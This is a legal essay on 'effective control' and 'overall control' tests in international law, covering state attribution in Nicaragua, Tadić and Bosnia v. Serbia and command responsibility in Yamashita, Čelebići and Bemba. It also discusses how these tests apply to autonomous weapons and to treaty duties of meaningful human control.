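Bosnia brought the disagreement before the ICJ when it sued Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men after capturing the town in July 1995. No country had sued another under the Genocide Convention before (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*). The Court agreed with the ICTY that the killings were genocide, and then had to decide whether Serbia was responsible for them.

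In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the ICJ (2007) found that the killers were not organs of the Serbian state under its own law, and that the Bosnian Serb army was not completely dependent on Belgrade. Belgrade's support had been very important, but the two leaderships had disagreed over strategy. The Court treated the disagreement as evidence that the Bosnian Serbs had a "qualified, but real, margin of independence" (para. 394).

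Bosnia's remaining argument depended on Article 8 of the articles on state responsibility. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted these articles in 2001. They are not a treaty, but the ICJ regards Article 8 as customary law. Article 8 attributes conduct to a state if the people who carried it out were "acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state. It does not define "control" or qualify it with an adjective such as "effective". In 1999 the ICTY had cited a draft with the same wording to support its view that the necessary degree of control varies. The ICJ interpreted the final text in light of *Nicaragua* and required effective control.

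Paragraph 400 also cleared up some of the confusion from 1986. Complete dependence and effective control are separate tests. A claimant who cannot prove complete dependence must prove either instructions or effective control for each operation in which violations occurred. In the example of the adviser who directs an attack on a village, control of the attack would apparently be enough, even if nobody ordered the contras to shoot their prisoners.

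Bosnia argued that genocide consists of many acts in different places, so the Court should ask who controlled the whole campaign. The Court disagreed, holding in paragraph 401 that the rules of attribution do not change with the type of wrongful act unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule. States that want a different test for one subject can therefore write it into a treaty.

The Court rejected overall control as a test for attribution, noting that the ICTY tries individuals and had not needed to rule on state responsibility. It also said that classification and attribution do not logically require the same test, since a state can be involved enough to make a war international without being responsible for a particular act in it. Its final objection was that a state is responsible only for its own conduct, and that overall control stretches the connection between conduct and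 responsibility "almost to breaking point". The Court said the test "may well be" suitable for classifying conflicts, but did not decide the matter.

The point about logic is convincing because the two questions have different purposes. Classifying a war determines which rules protect prisoners and civilians, whereas attributing a massacre determines which state has to make amends for it. The objection about stretching the link is weaker, since a government that helps to plan a militia's campaign is involved in what the militia does. Antonio Cassese, a judge in the *Tadić* appeal, defended its test in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* (2007). He complained that the Court had not tested its own rule against practice. The Court did reject overall control without discussing any of the four decisions, although it could have answered them fairly easily.

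The evidence on Srebrenica did not satisfy the effective control test. A Dutch study concluded that the general staff of the Bosnian Serb army had decided on the massacres, and a CIA study found no basis for implicating Belgrade's forces in them. The ICJ's summary of the judgment adds that such grave charges require "fully conclusive" evidence, including evidence of attribution. The Court held that the genocide was not Serbia's act. Bosnia would have had a much better chance under the overall control test, although Belgrade's ties with the Bosnian Serbs had been closer in earlier years than in July 1995.

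The Court nevertheless held that Serbia had breached a separate duty to *prevent* the genocide. That duty depends on a state's capacity to influence the killers, which can fall well short of controlling them. Serbia's political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs counted heavily in this finding, though they were not enough to attribute the genocide to Serbia.

### How the two tests coexist

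In its first judgment, in 2012, the International Criminal Court (ICC) called overall control the correct approach for classifying conflicts (para. 541). Thomas Lubanga, who had led a militia in Ituri, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, was accused of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. The Rome Statute makes this a crime in both international and internal wars, but under separate provisions, so the judges had to decide which kind of war this was. They found too little evidence that Uganda or Rwanda had overall control of the militia, treated the conflict as internal and convicted Lubanga under that provision.

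The ICJ and the ICTY never resolved their disagreement about attribution, and neither could overrule the other. This caused less trouble than one might expect because the ICTY had no power to hold a state responsible, so its view on state responsibility never decided a case, and the ICJ was willing to leave the classification of armed conflicts to others. Criminal courts could keep trying people while the ICJ decided claims between states. The disagreement would have done more damage if governments had been left to choose whichever test suited them, instead of courts with the authority to decide the real disputes before them.

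In *Nicaragua*, the Court used effective control to decide whether the contras' alleged violations of humanitarian law and human rights were acts of the United States. It used scale and effects for the *jus ad bellum* question. Overall control helps to determine which rules of *jus in bello* apply, but it does not show whether anyone broke them. It is therefore a mistake to say, as people sometimes do, that effective control belongs to *jus ad bellum* and overall control to *jus in bello*.

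| Legal question | What a court looks for | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Is the group in effect part of the state? | Complete dependence on the state | Contras: no. Bosnian Serb army in 1995: no |
| Did the group act for the state in this operation? | Instructions, direction or effective control of the operation | CIA-paid raiders: yes. Contras: no. Srebrenica: no |
| Has a foreign state's role made an internal war international? | Overall control of an organised armed group | *Tadić*: yes. *Lubanga*: no |
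| Was support for rebels an armed attack? | Sending armed bands, or substantial involvement in sending them, with the scale and effects of a regular attack | Alleged arms shipments to El Salvador's rebels: no |

Suppose the state that supplied the loitering munitions had also helped the group plan its campaign, but had no part in the attack on the bus. A criminal court could treat the war as international and try the crew for any grave breaches they had committed. The ICJ would still not attribute the attack to that state.

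### Other meanings of "effective control"

Lawyers also use "effective control" for several relationships besides a state's sponsorship of rebels, and its meaning depends on the legal question. In cases against military commanders, for example, it means the material ability to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes.

In the law of occupation, "effective control" describes an army's hold on territory. The ICJ found in *Congo v. Uganda* (2005) that Uganda had occupied Ituri and was therefore responsible for failing to prevent abuses there, even by rebel groups acting on their own account. In the same judgment, the Court refused to attribute to Uganda the conduct of a Congolese rebel movement that Uganda had trained and supported, because the evidence did not show that Uganda controlled the movement.

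Human rights courts use "effective control" to decide whether a state owes rights to people outside its borders. In *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1996), a Greek Cypriot woman had lost access to her property in northern Cyprus. The European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had "effective overall control" of the area because of the large number of Turkish troops there. It did not require proof that Turkey controlled the local authorities' policies in detail. The court's wording combined "effective control" and "overall control", which the ICJ and the ICTY would later treat as competing tests.

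*Al-Skeini v. United Kingdom* (2011) concerned Iraqi civilians who died during British security operations in and around Basra. The European Court of Human Rights confirmed that control of an area can make a state's human rights duties apply abroad, but it relied on the narrower ground that Britain had taken over some of the public powers of a government and its soldiers were exercising authority over the people who died. Britain therefore owed them human rights protection whether or not it effectively controlled all of south-eastern Iraq.

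The International Law Commission's 2011 articles on international organisations make responsibility for peacekeepers' conduct depend on whether the United Nations or the country that sent them had effective control over that conduct. Dutch courts considered this test in a case about Bosnian Muslim men whom Dutch peacekeepers had sent out of their compound at Srebrenica. In 2011 the appeal court in The Hague said that, even without a specific instruction, it mattered whether the Netherlands could have prevented what the soldiers did. It held the Netherlands liable, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2013. An unused power to prevent conduct could therefore count as effective control over peacekeepers, whereas in *Nicaragua* the ICJ had required proof that the United States had actually used its power over the contras.

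## How do courts decide whether a commander had effective control?

Judges ask whether a military commander could have prevented the crime or at least punished it, which is much the same question the Dutch courts asked about the Netherlands. A conviction can mean many years in prison, so prosecutors have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. They must prove that subordinates committed crimes and that a superior-subordinate relationship existed, which requires effective control. They must also prove that the commander knew about the crimes or should have realised (courts define this differently), and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or punish the culprits. The commander need not have ordered the crimes or wanted them.

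Suppose the crew in the bus attack knew that the bus was carrying only civilians, and the crew's commander was asleep in another town. The commander could still be guilty if the crew had announced its plan the evening before and the commander could have taken away the launcher but did not. If the crew had stopped taking anyone's orders weeks earlier, the commander would probably be innocent, regardless of rank. Because "commander" and "command responsibility" have settled legal meanings, Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, warns governments against using them in other senses when they discuss military AI.

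### A general who had lost control of his army

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japan's army in the Philippines in October 1944, days before American forces landed. According to the International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer*, his troops allegedly killed, tortured and raped thousands of civilians. Many of the victims died in Manila in February 1945, when naval troops kept fighting there even though Yamashita had ordered his forces to leave. By then he was in the mountains far to the north. He surrendered that September, and an American military commission had sentenced him to death by 7 December.

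The charge alleged that Yamashita had failed in his duty to control his troops and so permitted their atrocities, not that he had ordered them. The commission found that he had "failed to provide effective control", but never clearly stated that he had known what was happening or could have stopped it. *World War II Trials* calls this the most controversial of the trials on command responsibility, partly because the commission's members were not lawyers and worded their opinion badly.

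Yamashita's lawyers took the case to the US Supreme Court, which ruled against him by six votes to two in February 1946. Chief Justice Stone, writing for the majority, upheld the legality of the military commission that had tried Yamashita. He also held that the law of war obliges a commander to take the measures within his power to protect civilians and prisoners. The Court did not examine whether Yamashita had that power, because it regarded the evidence as a matter for the commission to assess.

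Justice Frank Murphy dissented from the ruling against General Yamashita, whom the Americans hanged three weeks later. Murphy thought the question that mattered was whether Yamashita had effective control of his troops. American forces had done everything they could to destroy his communications and his control over his men, and Murphy objected that, after succeeding, they condemned him for failing to keep control.

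Murphy's objection shows what was wrong with the commission's reasoning. If the commission inferred a lack of control from the crimes, and guilt from the lack of control, then a general would be guilty because his army had collapsed. The objection doesn't prove that Yamashita was innocent, since an army can lose touch with some units and still command others, and the commission found that Japanese officers had supervised many of the atrocities.

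### Articles 86 and 87

States wrote the duty into a treaty in 1977. Under Article 86(2) of Additional Protocol I, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors who knew, "or had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that it was happening or about to happen, and who failed to take "all feasible measures within their power" to stop or punish it. This wording addresses much of Murphy's complaint because it requires superiors to do only what is within their power.

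Article 87 deals with what commanders must do in advance. States must require commanders to prevent breaches of the Geneva Conventions and the protocol and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Commanders must also make sure their soldiers know the law, and act when they learn that people under their control have broken it or are about to. A commander who neglects to train anyone can therefore fail in this duty before any crime occurs. Article 86 applies only once a subordinate has committed a breach or is about to.

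Neither article explains who counts as a superior. Superiors are easy to identify in an army with ranks and written appointments, but the wars of the 1990s involved militias, improvised prison camps and politicians who gave orders without holding a military post.

### The camp commander without an appointment

In 1992, Bosnian Muslim and Croat forces held Bosnian Serb prisoners in a camp at Čelebići in central Bosnia, where guards murdered, tortured and raped some of them. The ICTY tried four men for these crimes. The cases against two of the men raised opposite questions about what counts as control.

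In November 1998, the trial judges convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp, even though the prosecution had no document appointing him to do so. They held in paragraph 378 of their judgment that a superior must have effective control over the people who commit the crimes, meaning the material ability to prevent and punish those crimes. The judges gave more weight to Mucić's power to discipline guards and release prisoners than to the missing document.

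Zejnil Delalić was a more prominent figure who coordinated Muslim and Croat forces in the area and later commanded a tactical group. The judges acquitted him because he lacked sufficient command and control over the camp and its guards. The prosecution appealed. IWPR, a news organisation that covered the trials, reported that prosecutors argued the ability to exercise influence should be enough.

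The ICTY (2001) rejected this argument. The appeal judgement describes effective control as a material ability to prevent *or* punish criminal conduct, "however that control is exercised" (para. 256). The judges said that "substantial influence" short of effective control had too little support in state practice and earlier decisions (para. 266, reproduced in the IRMCT's case law database under *Effective control v. substantial influence*).

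The "or" in "prevent or punish" widens the test considerably. An officer who is too far away to stop a shooting may still have effective control if he can arrest the gunman afterwards. A politician whom the gunman admires may have had a better chance of dissuading him, but that influence alone does not make the politician his superior. The ICJ later took the opposite approach to a state's duty to prevent genocide, holding in a case against Serbia that influence can be enough. The difference is reasonable because a commander can be sent to prison, while the ICJ case concerned only the responsibility of a state.

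The ICTY applied its rule to a politician in *Kordić and Čerkez*, also in 2001. According to an extract from the Case Matrix Network, the trial judges found that Dario Kordić, a Bosnian Croat leader, had "tremendous influence and power" in central Bosnia and sometimes issued military orders. But he was outside the formal command structure and lacked the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. The judges convicted him for his own part in a campaign of persecution rather than as a commander.

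The appeal judges in *Čelebići* also decided what a superior has to know. Under the ICTY's statute, it was enough that the superior "had reason to know" of the crimes. The judges read this narrowly, requiring that some information available to the superior gave notice of possible crimes (para. 241). The information could be general. For example, a commander might have reason to know after hearing that some soldiers were violent or had been drinking before a mission (para. 238). But a commander who had no such information was not guilty merely for failing to look for it.

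### What the Rome Statute changed

The Rome Statute, which states adopted four months before the *Čelebići* trial judgment, has separate rules for military and civilian superiors. Article 28(a) applies to military commanders and to anyone "effectively acting" as one. It covers crimes by forces under their "effective command and control, or effective authority and control as the case may be". In *Bemba*, the ICC (2016) held that both alternatives require the same level of control, and that "command" and "authority" describe how a person exercises it. Under either, the person must be materially able to stop the crimes, punish them or refer them to authorities that can prosecute (paras. 181–183).

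The larger change concerns knowledge. Under Article 28(a), a military commander is liable if they knew of the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known". In 2009, ICC judges took this to mean that a commander must try to find out. Suppose the crew's commander never asks for reports on its launches, so has no information about an earlier attack on a bus. The commander would probably be innocent under *Čelebići*, but could be guilty under Article 28(a) because of the failure to ask. How much a commander must ask remains unclear, partly because the trial judges in *Bemba* found that the accused had actually known, and so did not apply the lower standard (para. 196).

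Article 28(b) covers civilian superiors, such as ministers or factory managers. They must have known, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated", that their subordinates were committing or about to commit crimes. The crimes must also concern activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control. A minister who ignores a clear report about the bus could be liable, but one who never asks for reports probably would not be. This leniency makes some sense because civilians rarely have a military commander's power to discipline people at all hours.

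Article 28 also says that the crimes must have occurred "as a result of" the superior's failure to exercise control properly. The ICTY's statute contained no such words, and ICC judges have disagreed about what they add.

### The evidence in Bemba

Jean-Pierre Bemba led the Mouvement de libération du Congo (MLC), a rebel group in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In October 2002 he sent troops across the border to the Central African Republic to help its president, Ange-Félix Patassé, fight a rebellion. Over the next four and a half months some of them murdered, raped and robbed civilians. Bemba mostly stayed at his headquarters in Gbadolite, in Congo, and kept in touch by radio and satellite phone.

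Bemba's lawyers argued that his soldiers had come under the command of the Central African authorities. The trial judges replied that more than one superior can have effective control of the same troops (para. 185). Bemba's forces cooperated with the local authorities, as one would expect of soldiers who did not know the country, but he kept his authority over them (para. 699).

In paragraph 188, the judges listed ten kinds of evidence that may indicate effective control. The table groups most of them and adds what the judges found about Bemba.

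| Evidence of control | Findings about Bemba |
|---|---|
| Giving orders | He issued operational orders to the troops abroad, sometimes bypassing his general staff (paras. 700–701) |
| Having orders obeyed | The troops left when he ordered them to withdraw (para. 704) |
| Moving troops | He chose the units and commanders to send, in consultation with his staff (para. 700) |
| Appointing and removing people | He could appoint, promote and dismiss members of the movement (para. 697) |
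| Investigating and disciplining | He could set up inquiries and courts-martial, and used his disciplinary powers at least four times during the operation (paras. 697, 703) |
| Controlling money and equipment | He controlled the movement's funding, and his headquarters continued to supply the troops (paras. 697, 700) |
| Representing the force | He answered allegations in the media and dealt with the UN's representative (para. 702) |

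None of these is required. According to the IRMCT's *Indicators of effective control*, there is no definitive list, and judges must consider anything that might impede a superior's ability to prevent or punish crimes. In *Bemba*, the judges named three signs that control may be missing: someone else has exclusive authority, soldiers disregard orders, or the chain of command is weak or malfunctioning (para. 190).

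Judges look at how soldiers respond to orders in general, not just at whether they obeyed orders against committing crimes. Most armies officially forbid the crimes in command responsibility cases, so the accused can nearly always point to soldiers who disobeyed. If that were enough for an acquittal, the doctrine would almost never apply. The withdrawal in March 2003 was strong evidence against Bemba because his troops could hardly have left together on his instructions if he had lost control of them.

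### The conviction

On 21 March 2016 three trial judges unanimously convicted Bemba of murder and rape as war crimes and crimes against humanity, and of pillaging as a war crime. Three months later they sentenced him to 18 years.

Bemba responded to the allegations by setting up an inquiry in the first days of the operation, and a court-martial tried seven soldiers. He also gave a speech to his troops, sent two more missions to look into the reports, and wrote to the UN's representative and to the president of the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), which had published an account of the crimes.

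The trial judges called these measures limited in "mandate, execution, and/or results". Investigators in the first inquiry did not question suspects about murder or pursue reports of rape, and the seven soldiers stood trial only for looting small sums of money and minor items. The judges also thought Bemba's main aim was to protect the movement's image. They listed other things he could have done, such as training and supervising the troops properly, dismissing offenders, and keeping soldiers away from civilians. Another key measure was withdrawing the troops, which he considered in November 2002 but did not do until March 2003.

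### The acquittal

On 8 June 2018 the ICC (2018) overturned Bemba's conviction by three votes to two. The majority first reduced the case to the acts that the prosecution had properly charged: one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging (para. 119). It then held that the trial judges had made serious errors in finding that Bemba had not taken all necessary and reasonable measures.

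The majority based Bemba's acquittal on his response to the crimes and did not decide whether he had effective control, so it did not overturn the trial judges' findings about his orders, money and powers of discipline. A commander either meets the threshold for effective control or does not, but the measures a court can expect depend on how much power the commander actually had. Bemba could have final authority to punish his soldiers and still find it hard to investigate them in a foreign country (para. 173).

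Later defendants are most likely to quote paragraphs 169 and 170 of the judgment, which hold that a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure. Commanders may weigh a measure's benefits against its drawbacks, including its effect on their military operations, and may choose the least disruptive measure that they can reasonably expect to work. Judges must identify concrete measures that were available and that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken. They must not rely on hindsight or on a list of things the commander might have done.

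According to the majority, the trial judges had paid too little attention to Bemba's position as a "remote commander". A witness had testified that investigators relied on local people for contacts, languages and addresses. The trial judges had also found that Bemba made no effort to refer the matter to the Central African authorities. The majority said they had overlooked his uncontested statement that he had written to the country's prime minister to request an international inquiry.

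The majority also thought that the trial judges had too readily blamed Bemba for the poor results of his inquiries. A commander who sets up an independent inquiry has to let it do its work. A court can hold its failings against him only if it establishes that they were serious, that he knew of them, that they could be corrected and that he had the authority to correct them (para. 180). Bemba's wish to protect his movement's reputation did not count against him either, because a commander can be sincere about punishing rapists and also care about press coverage.

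The majority also objected that measures that fail to stop five hundred crimes might still have been adequate for the twenty or so that the prosecution has proved (para. 183). This is the least persuasive part of its reasoning, because a commander responds to the reports he has at the time, not to the incidents proved at a trial fifteen years later. If Bemba had credible reports of widespread rape, a response suited to a handful of cases would have been unreasonable even if prosecutors could eventually prove only a handful.

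The majority's reasoning was stronger on whether Bemba should have kept his soldiers away from civilians. The prosecution had not told him that it would hold this failure against him, and he said he would have argued that moving his troops risked exposing them to fire from their own side. It would be unfair to convict someone for omitting a measure that he never had a chance to discuss.

### The dissent

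Judges Monageng and Hofmański would have upheld the conviction. According to the ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018), one of their main objections was to how the majority reviewed the facts. Appeal judges normally defer to trial judges, who have heard the witnesses, and overturn a finding only if no reasonable court could have made it. The majority held instead that it must overturn any finding that it could reasonably call into doubt. The dissenters called this a significant and unexplained departure from the practice of every international criminal court. They said appeal judges who had doubts should review the evidence themselves or send the question back to a trial court.

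The dissenters thought the majority had relied on a fraction of the evidence and uncritically accepted Bemba's account of his difficulties in taking the required measures. Bemba had not identified any attempt to investigate that had proved impossible. The trial judges had considered the difficulties and rejected the argument because two of his missions had operated on Central African territory at the height of the fighting.

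Critics outside the court were most concerned about the reasoning on distance. Amnesty International warns in *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* that generally distinguishing between commanders by location would let remote commanders shirk their duties. A contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argues that the words "all" and "necessary" demand a lot of a commander, and that the majority set the bar quite low.

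The majority's ruling was narrower than these critics feared. It accepted that Bemba's difficulties had not wholly prevented him from investigating, and it faulted the trial judges for failing to assess the limits on his power, not for convicting a commander who was away from his troops. But Bemba did not need local guides to bring his troops home, and the majority said little about that beyond criticising how the trial judges treated his motives. It could also have ordered a new trial, which would have been the natural remedy for the trial judges' poor reasoning.

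The UN's tribunal for Rwanda had been stricter about commanders facing difficulties. On appeal in the case of Théoneste Bagosora, a senior defence ministry official during the 1994 genocide, it held that a crisis does not relieve a superior of the duty to act, according to another extract from the Case Matrix Network. The measures required depend on the superior's degree of effective control. Both courts therefore tie the duty to the commander's real power, and a future trial chamber could follow either without contradicting the other. It would still have to decide how hard a commander must try before difficulties excuse a failure to act.

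### Disputes that outlasted seventy years of cases

By 2018 judges had settled whether a superior needs a formal appointment, whether influence is enough, and what formal rank proves. Some lawyers had read *Čelebići* to mean that officers with legal authority must prove they lacked control, but the ICTY (2008) rejected that reading in *Hadžihasanović and Kubura*. Legal authority is a reasonable basis for assuming control at first, but the prosecution still has to prove control.

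Judges found it harder to agree on what the words "as a result of" in Article 28 require. In the same 2008 judgement, the ICTY confirmed that its prosecutors did not have to prove that a commander's failure had caused the crimes. At the ICC, the judges who sent Bemba to trial required a link but accepted that it was enough for his failure to have increased the risk of crimes. The trial judges said only that the prosecution did not have to prove that the crimes would not have happened without his failure (paras. 211–213). In *Separate Opinion*, Steiner (2016) favoured requiring a high probability that a commander who did his duty would have prevented the crime.

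The two tests can give different results in the same case. Suppose crimes occur on 60 of every 100 patrols under a negligent commander, and would have occurred on 40 under a diligent one. Diligence would have prevented 20 of the 60 crimes, so there is a one in three chance that it would have prevented any particular one. The first test would allow a conviction because the negligence increased the risk. Judge Steiner's would not, because there is no high probability that the negligence made the difference. If a diligent commander would have reduced the figure to three patrols, the chance would be 95 per cent and both tests would be met. In practice nobody has such figures, so judges have to estimate what soldiers would have done under a better commander.

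The causal requirement is even harder to apply to a commander's failure to punish, because failing to punish a murder cannot have caused that murder. It may well encourage another, but a court would then need evidence about both murders.

Judges also disagree about what the commander is guilty of. The trial judges in *Bemba* treated Article 28 as making commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes, but said that this differs from committing them (paras. 171–174). Some ICTY judges thought the commander's offence was the failure of duty. In his opinion concurring in the acquittal, Judge Eboe-Osuji based the commander's responsibility on endangerment (ICC, 2018). German law avoids some of the difficulty by splitting the offence. A commander who knowingly lets soldiers commit a war crime is punishable for that crime, while one who negligently fails to supervise them commits a separate,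 lesser offence.

Finally, suppose a new commander takes over the crew the day after it destroys the bus, learns what happened and does nothing. Article 87 requires commanders to act when they discover that people under their control have committed breaches. But in 2003 the ICTY's appeal judges held, by three votes to two, that a superior is not criminally responsible for crimes that subordinates committed before he took command. Five years later, in *Orić*, three of the five appeal judges indicated they disagreed with that ruling, but the court left it in place because it could decide the case without revisiting the question.

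## Do these tests carry over from people to weapons?

Courts developed these tests to decide how much power some people had over others, but lawyers have proposed treating munitions in ways similar to rebels or soldiers. The table compares the three existing tests with the proposed treaty duty.

| | Effective control of an operation | Overall control of a group | Effective control of subordinates | Meaningful human control |
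|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what is under control? | People outside the state's own forces | An organised armed group | Soldiers or other subordinates | A weapon, or its effects |
| Must someone have used the control? | Yes | Yes, at least by helping to organise, coordinate or plan | No, the ability to prevent or punish is enough | Disputed |
| What does it cover? | The operation in which the violation occurred | The group's military activity in general | The subordinates who committed the crime | Disputed, though Article 36 wanted each individual attack |
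| When does anyone judge it? | Afterwards | Afterwards | Afterwards | Before launch, perhaps during the attack, and afterwards |
| What if it is missing? | The act is not the state's on this ground | The state's support does not make the war international | The superior is not liable as a superior | The state has breached the treaty |

### Power that nobody used

Suppose the state that supplied the munitions for the bus attack had kept a code that could disable them in flight, but never sent it. The ICJ would probably regard this as potential control, like the American power to end aid to the contras, and would not attribute the attack to the state. If the crew's commander had the code, knew what the crew was planning and did nothing, the failure to use it would help to convict the commander.

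Governments haven't agreed on which approach a weapons standard should follow. The ICRC read some of the expert group's draft measures as requiring only that users *can* take them. According to a United Nations transcript, the United States thought "can" was too weak for the measure on limiting a weapon's effects, because merely being able to limit them does not satisfy IHL.

The American objection is a good one for limits on area and time, which achieve nothing unless somebody sets them. It doesn't work for an abort button, because a supervisor who watches a lawful attack and lets it continue has exercised judgement without pressing the button. A treaty could therefore require people to set limits in every case but require only that they be able to abort.

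### Why missing control has the opposite effect

A lack of control tends to free the state or the commander from responsibility under the existing tests, but it would itself breach a treaty duty to maintain control.

Making the test stricter also has opposite effects for people and for weapons. Suppose judges score control from 0 to 10, and a government scores 5 for its control over a militia and 5 for its control over its own munitions. If the law required a score of 7 for both, the government would not be responsible for the militia's crimes, but it would breach the weapons treaty. If the law required only 3, the government would be responsible for the militia's crimes and would comply with the treaty.

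Anyone who borrows a threshold from the case law therefore has to check whether lowering it would make the new rule stricter or looser. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), a humanitarian journal, argues for overall control rather than the ICJ's test for attacks involving artificial intelligence, because it is extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a violation when human control over the weapons is eroding. Overall control could help victims in a case about a state-sponsored militia, although the ICJ has rejected it as a test for attribution. But it would be far too easy to satisfy as a definition of meaningful human control, because anyone who plans a mission and launches a munition has helped to organise what the munition does.

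In the doctoral thesis *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law*, Akkus (2020) uses the ICJ's tests of dependence and control to help define meaningful human control. Akkus concludes that such control exists only if the weapon cannot select a target or attack it without human input. This standard is defensible, but it does not obviously follow from the ICJ's decisions. In the genocide case, the Court accepted that controlling an operation could be enough without ordering each killing. A commander who chooses the time, area and type of target has arguably directed an operation in the ICJ's sense, even if the munition finds the target by itself.

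The reversal also changes the incentives of governments and officers. A government that sponsors rebels may prefer to keep its distance from their operations to avoid responsibility for them, but a treaty duty to control weapons would remove that advantage for weapons. After a bad strike, evidence that officers had closely controlled the munition would help their government under the treaty but might also help a prosecutor convict the officers.

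None of this happens unless the treaty makes control a duty in its own right. Australia told the expert group that control and human judgement are a means of complying with IHL, not a distinct obligation, and Israel said much the same. On that view, launching a munition that nobody controls would breach no obligation if the munition happened to hit only military radars.

The closest precedent for punishing a lack of control is the conviction of General Yamashita. Justice Murphy objected to it because American forces had themselves destroyed the general's control. His objection has much less force when a commander launches a munition that nobody can contact, because that commander has chosen to give up control. But the objection would apply fully if the munition's radio link was working at launch and the enemy then jammed it.

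### The state that launched the munition

The ICJ's control tests have no role in deciding whether the strike in the weather-radar example was an act of the state. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, explains that armed forces are organs of the state under Article 4 of the articles on state responsibility, so what their members do on duty is the state's own conduct, whichever weapon they use. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I also makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces".

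Some lawyers nevertheless think that highly autonomous weapons create an attribution problem. Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2022), as Gaeta summarises it, assumes that some human act must have caused the breach. If an operator can override the weapon, Boutin finds that act in the decisions of the leaders who authorised the system and set its parameters. If nobody can intervene after launch, Boutin considers the link to human conduct too weak and proposes treating the weapon as if it acted under the state's direction and control, within the meaning of Article 8.

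Gaeta replies that if the decision to deploy the weapon is a sufficient link in one case, it is hard to see why it would not be in the other. More fundamentally, the International Law Commission did not make attribution depend on causation. A soldier's act is attributed to the state because the soldier is performing a state function. Gaeta also warns that governments could exploit the opposite view by blaming unlawful attacks on software that nobody can explain or predict.

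Gaeta has the better argument. Boutin wants to ensure that the state is responsible, but Article 8 would add a control test that victims would not otherwise have to meet. The technicians' families might then have to prove effective control of the operation, and the government could answer that the munition was out of anyone's control. Pacholska's *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) avoids this problem by suggesting that weapons able to rewrite their own rules should count as state agents, much like organs. This gives the right result, but so does the ordinary rule, as long as a member of the armed forces launches the weapon.

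Attribution shows only whose act the strike was, so the families would still have to show that it was unlawful. They could argue that a fresh check was feasible and that the duty of precautions required one. The government might call the strike an honest mistake. Some lawyers think the targeting rules implicitly allow honest and reasonable mistakes, but Gaeta thinks a state that makes such a mistake can still break many of the rules, including the ban on attacking civilians.

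The Pentagon uses the term "unintended engagements" for force against people or objects that its operators did not mean to target. Kgomosotho objects that most of these, if not all, are indiscriminate attacks, which IHL prohibits outright, and that promising to "minimise" them implies that some are acceptable. This is probably too broad, since a sound weapon can malfunction during a careful attack. But the munition in the example could not distinguish a military radar from a weather radar with the same signal, so sending it into an area that might contain both was much closer to an indiscriminate attack than to an accident.

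Overall control doesn't affect who was responsible for the strike, but it could affect the criminal charges. As Gaeta points out, the Rome Statute makes attacking civilian objects a war crime only in international conflicts. If the commander were fighting for a rebel army, prosecutors' ability to charge anyone with destroying the radar could depend on whether a foreign state had overall control of that army. In either kind of conflict, prosecutors could charge someone with intentionally attacking the technicians.

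### A machine cannot commit the crime

Suppose a general was in charge of the commander who launched the munition. Command responsibility would apply to the general only if a subordinate committed a crime. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro 2023) argues that the crime must be complete, including the mental element. The munition cannot have intended anything, so if the commander also lacked the required intent, there is no crime for which the general could answer.

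Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) finds all three requirements of command responsibility "increasingly strained" by autonomous weapons, and notes that commanders often lack technical expertise. A general who doesn't understand how the munition recognises radars can more plausibly deny knowing that it might kill civilians.

One proposed solution is to treat the weapon as the subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that a person's control over such a weapon resembles an officer's control over soldiers. According to Spadaro's account, they point out that people can withdraw or replace the weapon, direct its operations, and limit its area, targets and running time. They also think that the weapon need only carry out the physical part of the crime and that its lack of intent need not matter,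 because a superior may be liable for failing to prevent a killing by a soldier who has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity.

Spadaro replies that armed forces make the same decisions about all their weapons, including rifles, which nobody considers subordinates. Several indicators of control in *Bemba*, such as promotion, discipline and ideology, make sense only for people. Also, people are excused from criminal responsibility only in exceptional cases, whereas a machine can never form criminal intent.

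Spadaro adds that a superior lacks effective control over a machine because the superior cannot punish it or hand it over to prosecutors. This argument is weaker than the one about the missing crime, because courts require the material ability to prevent *or* punish crimes, and someone with an abort button may well be able to prevent one.

The analogy could also help the person who launched the weapon. Crootof's *War Torts* observes that if lawyers compare the weapon to a rogue soldier, whoever deployed it is directly liable only for ordering the unlawful act or directly contributing to it. The commander who launched the munition would be treated as a supervisor who failed to stop someone else's attack. A defence lawyer could then quote the *Bemba* appeal on the difficulties remote commanders face, even though this commander was remote only because the munition flew away from the launch site.

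### What a general has to do after the first mistake

Command responsibility still applies to the people who use the weapon. If the commander had deliberately sent the munition to attack a weather station, and the general had known of the plan and done nothing, the munition's autonomy would not excuse the general.

An unexpected malfunction is harder to prosecute. The commander may have had no criminal intent the first time, in which case neither the commander nor the general is guilty. After that, as Spadaro explains, both are "on notice" that the munition may hit civilian transmitters. To avoid liability for later crimes, the general might have to withdraw the munition until engineers correct the profile.

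Spadaro derives further precautions from the measures that courts expect of superiors. Superiors can train operators to recognise likely malfunctions and deactivate the system, restrict where and for how long they use it, and demand reports after attacks. The reports matter most here because without them the general might never learn that the first "air-defence radar" was a weather radar tracking a storm.

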